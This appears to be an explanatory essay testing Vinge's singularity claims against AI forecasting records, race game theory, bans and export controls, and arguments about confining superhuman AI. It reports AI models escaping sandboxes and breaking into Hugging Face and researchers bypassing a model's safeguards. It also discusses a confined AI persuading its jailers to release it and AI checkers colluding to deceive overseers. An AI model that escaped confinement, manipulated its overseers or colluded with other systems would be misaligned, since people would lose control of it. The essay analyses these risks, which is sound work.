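The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In its best-known work, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which an imaginary company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were later. They moved their dates later during 2025, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.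 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November 2026 the group revised its forecast again, and it now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the revision, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. So even when a breakthrough is forecast to be only a year or two away, a single revision can move its date by a year. Vinge's own forecast allowed for more uncertainty, with a range of 25 years.

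### How the scenario has fared

*AI 2027* contains many predictions that people can check without waiting for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Later in 2026, it raised the 65% estimate to between 70% and 90%.

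Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group later judged the real lead to be two months at most.

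The group reached 65% by averaging the results within each category first, because almost half of its predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The group was also grading its own work, and it admitted that some of what it had written was already true at publication. But forecasters outside the group have been impressed too. Members of the company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario in 2025 and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive. A year later, they thought many of the specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

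The largest surprise was that the scenario, which was too fast about test scores, may have been too slow about AI speeding up AI research, the process that was supposed to produce superintelligence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario, which Lifland and colleagues called "very unexpected". Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

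### Smooth curves

Some quantities have been very predictable. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as developers train with more computing power. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

However, knowing a model's loss isn't enough to predict what it will be able to do. In one test, a person takes a sensible bet and loses, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse than smaller ones because they judged the decision by its result. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it got nearly every question right.

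METR tries to chart AI ability directly by measuring time horizons, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of each task's difficulty. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Length here means the time people take, not the time the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

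The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. Growth was roughly exponential throughout, but the rate changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

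Someone who started from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and assumed a doubling every 210 days would have predicted between seven and eight hours for November 2026. Using 135 days gives about 23 hours, which is quite close. The same uncertainty about the doubling time also makes a forecast much less certain the further ahead it looks. A doubling time of 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in one year and 11 in two, whereas 110 days multiplies it by 10 in one year and 100 in two.

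Revising forecasts in response to the latest news didn't reliably improve them either. In January 2026 a METR researcher forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher then wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The November figure of 27 hours was far closer to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

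Changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and could plausibly be 2.3 times longer or shorter.

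Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Some of the apparent speed of past progress may come from AI moving through that easier range.

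### What the curves left out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, but most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam had to convert scores from a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But if the gap is anywhere near this large, someone could forecast METR's chart perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI would take over.

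The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears in the chart. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their model training.

Forecasts of social effects have been less reliable still. Forecasters who overestimated coding scores for 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Particular events are even harder to predict. On 3 July 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode on how expectations had changed that year. It now carries a note that it was recorded before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. People had worried for years about an AI escaping from a test, but recognizing that possibility is much easier than predicting when it will happen and who the victim will be.

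### AI as a forecaster

AI might also improve foresight. The forecasting platform Metaculus has tested this by entering AI bots against its own professional forecasters. To score one forecaster against another, it divides the probability the first gave to the actual outcome by the probability the second gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If a professional gives an event 70% and a bot gives it 60%, the professional gains 15 points if the event happens and loses 29 if it doesn't. The formula rewards honest probabilities because forecasters who exaggerate their confidence will lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right.

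In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a 22% higher probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead is equivalent to 50.1% instead of 50%. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than 90% of the time.

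Results from other contests are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and in September AI systems took the first two places in the next one. The best human forecasters still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals in Wilson's summer comparison beat every bot.

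A bot that forecasts as well as the best people makes good forecasts cheap enough that a government could request thousands every morning, but it doesn't let anyone see further ahead. Bots may soon forecast better than people, just as they overtook people at chess, though the same progress would also make the world change faster. If a forecaster can cope with twice as much change but change happens twice as fast, the forecaster will see no more years ahead than before.

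The contests also test only a small part of foresight. Two typical questions from Metaculus's spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Each has a definite answer within months, and a forecaster can start from past deliveries or from how long other companies took to file. Someone has also already decided that these questions are worth asking. Nobody knows how well bots would forecast an economy twenty years ahead or think of important developments that the question writers missed.

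### Why the record can't settle the matter

So far, AI seems to have been no harder to forecast than other new technologies. Trends in loss and time horizons have continued, though with large changes in speed, while particular abilities, revenues and arrival dates have surprised people in both directions. If the recent acceleration continues, forecasting will become harder because small errors about the rate of progress will grow more quickly into large errors about the result. But no series of forecasts is yet long enough to show that forecasting has become harder.

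Every forecast scored so far was about a time before superhuman intelligence. Such forecasts should look ordinary whether or not prediction becomes impossible once superhuman intelligence arrives, so the results are not evidence against that limit. They count only against the view that prediction fails well before then.

People disagree about what follows even when they accept the same recent evidence. After METR's November assessment, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. For the process to keep accelerating, better AI has to do more research, the extra research has to produce better AI, and a shortage of computing power for experiments must not hold it back. A doubling of speed rules out the most severe shortages, but one could still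 begin later, when there are many more AI researchers using the same number of chips.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity, so trusting whoever has the best record can't settle the question either. The participants also made forecasts for 2100. If superhuman minds arrive before then, those forecasts will be among the first direct tests of whether prediction fails beyond that point, although nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

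## Whether competition makes superhuman AI unavoidable and confinement futile

Vinge thought people would not be able to choose against creating superhuman intelligence, even if they doubted that they could foresee life after it. He wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He mentioned Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where a law forbids building machines in the likeness of a human mind, and argued that such a law in the real world "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

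His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. A state or firm that gives up this advantage loses to one that doesn't.
3. No law or custom will restrain everyone who could build a superhuman mind.
4. So a ban only decides who builds it first.

The first premise fits most automation so far, but it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same essay, where Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool. If its builder can't direct it, the builder may gain nothing by being first. The argument can still hold if nobody knows which advance will be the last useful one. Suppose each of ten successive models doubles its owner's income and the eleventh escapes its owner's control. The owner should stop at ten, but will probably continue if it expects the eleventh to be like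 the others.

### When racing is the best choice

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing for superhuman AI and holding back. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average. If both hold back, they share the benefits of weaker AI, worth 60 to each. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
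| A holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If B holds back, A gets 100 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, the better one whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 50, although they would each have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument depends on the real situation being similar.

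But these payoffs leave out the deadly fear. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both states with −100, including a state that held back. The average payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| A races | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

A should still race if B races, but it should now hold back if B holds back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are each stable if both states expect them. With these numbers, A should hold back if it is at least 64% sure that B will. Racing stops being dominant once the chance of disaster passes 20%. If a second racer would make both states cut corners, raising the chance of disaster from 30% to more than 53%, A should hold back even if it is certain that B will race.

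This helps only if both states believe in the danger. If B's government puts the risk at 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A may then have to race as well. Vinge went further and claimed that progress would continue even if every government was afraid.

Verification can make restraint work even without a shared danger. In the first table, suppose inspectors might detect A's cheating early enough for B to catch up and make the race even. Cheating then gives A 100 if it goes undetected and 50 if it is detected, so A should hold back if inspectors detect more than 80% of cheating. If detection also brought sanctions that lowered A's payoff by 30, a detection rate above 50% would be enough.

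What the inspectors reveal matters, however. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams or making them more hostile to one another could increase the danger, but so could letting them know one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. Inspectors would do better to report whether each side is keeping to the limit than how far ahead it is.

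Restraint is also easier when few people could break it. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, A can be 90% sure that one rival will, but only 59% sure that all five will, which is less than the 64% it needs. Advanced AI currently depends on chips that very few companies can make, using printing machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training. As methods improve, a given ability takes fewer chips and more people will be able to reach it, which favours Vinge in the long run.

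### Human cloning and biological weapons

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. By 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai had cloned monkeys. Cloning a person is probably possible, but there is no credible report that anyone has done it, and dozens of countries forbid it.

This counts against the idea that people will do whatever technology allows. It is a poor test of Vinge's argument, though, because cloning offers hardly any competitive advantage. A state that cloned its best general would have to wait forty years for the clone to be ready to command, and the clone might choose another career. The weak incentive also explains why one violation of a related norm didn't start a race. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no government hurried to produce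 edited babies.

Biological weapons are a better test because armies wanted them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this in 1992. The treaty has no inspection system, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001.

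Vinge's third premise was right in this case, since the ban did not restrain everyone. But the second was wrong, because the United States gave up its germ weapons and did not lose to the country that kept them. Germs are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own people, and the Americans still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The pressure to keep developing AI is stronger, because AI is much more useful than germs and companies can sell it in peacetime. But a superhuman mind that its builder couldn't direct would be more like a germ weapon, since it could also harm the builder's own side.

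Even if Vinge is right that no ban will hold indefinitely, a ban could still delay superhuman AI by a decade or more. If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving for ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving for fifty.

### The American government and two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found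 they could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to look for software flaws.

According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations.

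So a government can make a leading company withdraw its best models almost immediately, which contradicts any reading of Vinge in which states are powerless over AI. But the order restricted access, not development. Anthropic kept the models and released their successors in November, although losing its foreign employees' access may have slowed its research for a few weeks. The order also singled out foreigners, which looks more like a state guarding an advantage than giving one up.

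OpenAI also limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that month, at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it. Licensing controls who may release a model and when, but it does little to stop a company from building one, especially if the government wants to use it.

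### A proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is close to the kind of law Vinge thought would fail. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

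Neither is law, so they are not evidence of whether a ban would work. They do show that some politicians in the leading country are willing to give up the advantage that Vinge thought too compelling to refuse. Congress has not passed the bill so far, but this is only weak support for Vinge, since most bills fail, for many different reasons.

If the bill passed and other countries did nothing, Vinge's argument would apply to it directly. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of their nearest foreign rival, which continues at its own pace. The ban would then delay superhuman AI by about nine months and change who builds it. The delay would be longer if the rival had been relying on American chips and published research, and could be much longer if the rival's government responded with a ban of its own.

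### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading labs share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more able. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

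Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs wouldn't be left behind, which means they accepted Vinge's point that anyone who holds back alone loses ground. They also wrote that competition "drives progress" and that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. If they meant it, their payoffs are closer to those in the second table than to those in the first.

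Statements like these are easy to make, and a company that intended to race would benefit if its rivals believed them. But continuing to race isn't proof of bad faith either, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to keep racing while asking for a rule that binds everyone. In September Axios published a report headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

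OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox. Two months later, it was still one of the leading developers. A leader can evidently stop for a short time without losing its place, but this does not show what would happen if it stopped for good.

Constantin points out that the November proposal did not include a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for cheating. It did suggest measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions.

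Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a few days earlier. He admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

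Still, Kaplan thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve science problems. Labs could game the measure, or obey the limit and keep competing by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

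Checking compliance may be easier than choosing the limit. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment because it could help other developers go faster. METR saw that evidence, but Anthropic's rivals would have to rely on METR's account of it. The competitive pressure Vinge described therefore makes verification harder, but not impossible.

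### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Even if nobody can prevent superhuman minds, people might be able to confine them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but thought people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules and examine their results before using them. Vinge called such confinement "intrinsically impractical".

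To argue against physical confinement, Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, an example of what he calls weak superhumanity. The prisoner has about 2,700 years to think during each of the jailers' days, and eventually gives them advice that leads to its release.

A confined AI would have plenty of time to plan its escape but may not have much information. Vinge imagined it succeeding after some years of its own time, but three of its years last only 95 seconds outside, enough for its jailers to say perhaps 250 words. It would learn little about them from so few words and would have to rely on what it already knew. That might include a great deal about people, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. The lack of new information is a good objection to Vinge's argument only if the AI starts out ignorant of people.

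In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in text conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to let it out. He reported persuading them to release it in three games out of five. This is weak evidence that confinement would fail, because he never published the conversations and the volunteers knew that no real machine would escape. But he was a much weaker prisoner than a superhuman AI would be, since he thought no faster than the volunteers did.

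The operators of a confined AI can make escape harder by limiting what it tells them. If it may only choose from a list of ten answers, each choice carries at most 3.3 bits. English has about one bit per character, so a thousand such choices carry no more information than a page or so of text. Operators could also accept only work that a simple program can check, such as a mathematical proof in Lean. They would learn that a theorem was true without reading anything the AI had written. No program can check a plan for an economy or a war in this way, so confinement would most reduce the AI's usefulness for the work that states most want done.

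### Rules that make a machine less useful

Vinge's argument against built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, was different. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. He still found the dream of a machine bound by such rules wonderful, and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

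This argument depends on the same premises as the argument that bans are futile, so anything that reduces the pressure to race weakens it too. Suppose a machine without rules earns its owner 100 a year and a machine with rules earns 80, but the machine without rules has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. If an accident costs the owner 200, the machine without rules still earns more on average, 90 to 80. If the law makes the owner pay for the full 1,000 in damage, that machine's average earnings fall to 50, and the machine with rules becomes more profitable. Liability can't help with the worst accidents, because no one would survive to sue.

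In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The escape shows that confinement can fail, but it does not show that every form of confinement must fail.

### Drexler's later position

Drexler later questioned whether superhuman AI had to be an agent that needed confining. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get superhuman results from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. One system might design a chip, another look for faults in the design, and a third estimate its cost. Each would stop when its task was finished, and none would need long-term goals of its own or long periods to think about its confinement.

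Systems could also check one another. If each of three checkers misses 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if they share a blind spot, or cooperate to deceive people, all three could miss up to 10%. In a 2022 essay, Drexler argued that developers could make such cooperation unlikely by giving the systems different training, knowledge and objectives, and by restricting how they communicate.

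Drexler's proposal is a good answer to Vinge's argument against confinement, because it leaves no single mind to plan an escape. It is a weaker answer to his argument about competition. An agent that runs a whole project saves its owner from having to divide up the work, and developers already sell such agents. People would still have to choose Drexler's safer way of organising superhuman ability over a more convenient one.

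Drexler also gave a reason to think they might, arguing in a 2018 talk that AI could make the world so much richer that fighting over the proceeds would hardly be worthwhile. Suppose two states each have half the world's resources, AI multiplies the total by 1,000, and each state values each doubling of its own wealth equally. A state that shares equally gets about 10 doublings, and a state that takes everything gets about 11. Trying to take everything is then a mistake if it has more than about a 9% chance of leaving the state no better off than it started. In the first table, mutual restraint would be worth about 91 instead of 60. But many governments care about being stronger than their rivals, and they would value the eleventh doubling much more.

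### Whether containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that computer science rules out perfect confinement. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program would harm people. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program will do harm only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's result for it would also reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this correctly for every P, so the checker can't exist.

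The proof is sound, but people confining an AI don't need such a checker. They can refuse to run any program they can't prove safe, though they will reject some harmless ones. Engineers have proved that particular pieces of software will never crash, even though nobody can write a program that determines this for all software. Gabriel Melo and colleagues gave a similar reply in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), proposing to build AI from components already proved to be aligned, and to require it to stop after a finite number of steps, instead of judging an arbitrary system afterwards.

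This reply leaves two large problems. First, proving that a machine will do no harm requires a precise definition of harm, and nobody knows how to write one for a machine that acts in the world. Second, developers who reject everything they can't prove safe may also reject nearly everything useful, so Vinge's worry about less cautious rivals applies again. These practical problems, rather than Turing's theorem, make confinement look difficult.

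### How the outcome could be both inevitable and unpredictable

Vinge thought that the singularity was inevitable if it was possible, and that nobody could predict what would follow. These claims are compatible because the first is about the time leading up to the singularity and the second is about the time after it.

But calling superhuman AI inevitable is also a forecast, and a very ambitious one, because it covers the behaviour of every government and company. Similar reasoning about nuclear weapons proved too pessimistic. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Only six had openly tested one by then, and nine countries have them now. The weapons gave their owners a great advantage, but most states did without them because of treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making the fuel.

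The strongest versions of Vinge's two claims undermine each other. If nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, nobody can know that the first to build it will benefit, so competitors have no rational motive to race. They might still race out of habit, or because each earlier step had paid off, but Vinge's argument would then depend on their making a mistake that others might persuade them to avoid.

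Believing that the race is inevitable can also help make it so. In the second table, A should hold back if it is at least 64% sure that B will. If everyone tells both governments that restraint is hopeless, neither will be that sure, and both will race.

In 1998 Vinge himself noted how persuasive such predictions can be. Yudkowsky had argued in his commentary that the singularity was good and practically certain, and that deliberate attempts to avoid it would only make extinction more likely. Vinge wanted to agree, but observed that many successful ideologies had paired "Good Thing" with "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true, though he added that the combination is sometimes true.

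He also described a worst-case race between two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and when the race comes down to its last few hours, both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". In the same replies, he called a slow transition much safer and hoped for one. So even if competition guarantees that someone will build superhuman AI, the intensity of that competition could still affect who survives.

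In 1993 Vinge allowed for some influence of this kind. He wrote that people are "the initiators" and can establish initial conditions that make some outcomes less hostile than others. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. The comparison is more hopeful than he made it sound, because ski patrols who set off avalanches on purpose can make sure nobody is on the slope without predicting where each block of snow will land.

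## Whether planning makes sense if the future is unpredictable

People can set good initial conditions only if they have some idea which conditions are good. Bostrom argued in 1998 that the strongest form of the unpredictability claim leaves them without one:

1. Nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after superintelligence.
2. People have a reason to choose one action over another for the sake of that world only if they can anticipate some difference between the results.
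3. So nobody has a reason to steer towards a good version of that world.

This doesn't show that the claim is false, because a true claim can have discouraging consequences. Bostrom disputed the first premise, arguing that the people who build a superintelligence can influence what it values.

The first premise is also much stronger than most readings of the claim. Planning can still make sense when details are missing, the forecast is vague, or nobody would understand the outcome, as long as one action makes a good outcome more likely than another does. A driver doesn't know whether she will crash this year, but she knows that a seat belt would help if she did. Bostrom's conclusion follows only if no evidence could ever favour one action over another.

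Someone who accepts both premises can still care about the years before superintelligence and try to prevent a war between two states racing to build it.

### A claim that stops enquiry

Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He also quoted Sandberg, who had compared the claim that the future is unknowable to a believer ending a discussion with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg thought the claim also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the change as all-powerful. Hanson's complaint doesn't refute the claim, but if everyone who believes it stops looking, nobody will find out if it is wrong.

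Vinge agreed that people should speculate about superhuman minds. If the take-off was soft, he wrote, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so". The condition is odd because people could learn as they went along in a slow transition, whereas in one that took a hundred hours they would have only the plans they had already made. Presumably he thought nobody could influence a hard take-off once it began.

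Vinge also told the novelist David Brin that people could compare scenarios to learn which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. He compared two futures himself, one where software progress stalls and one that leads to the singularity. In the second, he guessed, people might be describing the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. He could make that forecast without knowing what a superhuman mind would do. Fourteen years later, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now routinely talk about training and rewarding their models.

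### When two policies tie

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require safety tests before companies train more capable models. If a good outcome is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0, the expected value of each policy equals its percentage chance of a good outcome.

| What the government believes | Chance of a good outcome with tests | Chance without tests | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
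| Nothing favours either policy | 50% | 50% | A tie |
| Tests help very slightly | 51% | 50% | Tests |
| Tests might help or harm, and the evidence is mixed | Anywhere from 40% to 62% | 50% | Disputed |

In the first row, the government has no reason to prefer either option. The tie depends on the two chances being equal, so it would also hold at 5% each. In the second row, a single percentage point is enough to justify the tests, provided they cost less than one unit on the same scale. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, that point is worth 80 million lives on average, so a government that knows very little can still have a strong reason to act. But it needs some justification for the extra point, because if it made up the 51%, the first row still describes its situation.

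### Lenman, Greaves and the old lady

The third row resembles the problem philosophers call cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are ignorant of nearly all the long-run effects of their actions, so a moral theory that judges actions by their consequences can't guide them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story about his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau, who said that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

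Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* that much smaller actions have the same problem. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay can change which child a couple conceives that day, and everything the child later does is then a consequence of it. Such effects don't cancel out in practice. If an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero.

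Greaves argues that these effects still shouldn't influence the decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The difference in expected value therefore depends only on the visible benefit. Lenman had rejected the rule of giving possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another, because the results depend on how people list the possibilities. Greaves replies that this objection rules out only the unrestricted form of the rule. People rely on some version of it when they give even odds on a coin they haven't examined, and doctors do too when they interpret medical trials in the standard way.

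She thinks another kind of case is a real problem. Sometimes there are good reasons to expect the long-run effects of an action to be better than those of the alternative, good reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is giving people bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. (Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), denies that the old lady and the bed nets differ in this way, and thinks cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves does.)

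Many plans for AI, like the bed nets, could help or do harm. A pause in development might give safety researchers time to catch up. It might also let computer chips accumulate, making progress more abrupt when development resumes, or give the lead to developers who ignore the pause.

### A tie that new evidence doesn't break

Mogensen doubts that such mixed evidence justifies any single probability. He represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, each consistent with the evidence. Under the maximality rule, which he finds plausible, the person should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set. In the third row of the table, tests have a higher expected value under some functions but not others, so the person should prefer neither policy.

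She isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, new evidence that moved the range up a point, to between 41% and 63%, would break the tie, but the functions would still disagree after that change.

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. San Francisco once spent $105,000, which donors covered, to let a boy who had been treated for leukaemia play Batman's sidekick for a day. Bed nets save a child from malaria for about $4,500, so the same money would have saved about 23 children. Yet Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good overall needn't prefer the bed nets, because their indirect effects matter so much and are so hard to judge. If he is right, the same probably goes for AI policy, and Bostrom's discouraging conclusion would follow from the evidence being too mixed, without assuming that the future is unknowable.

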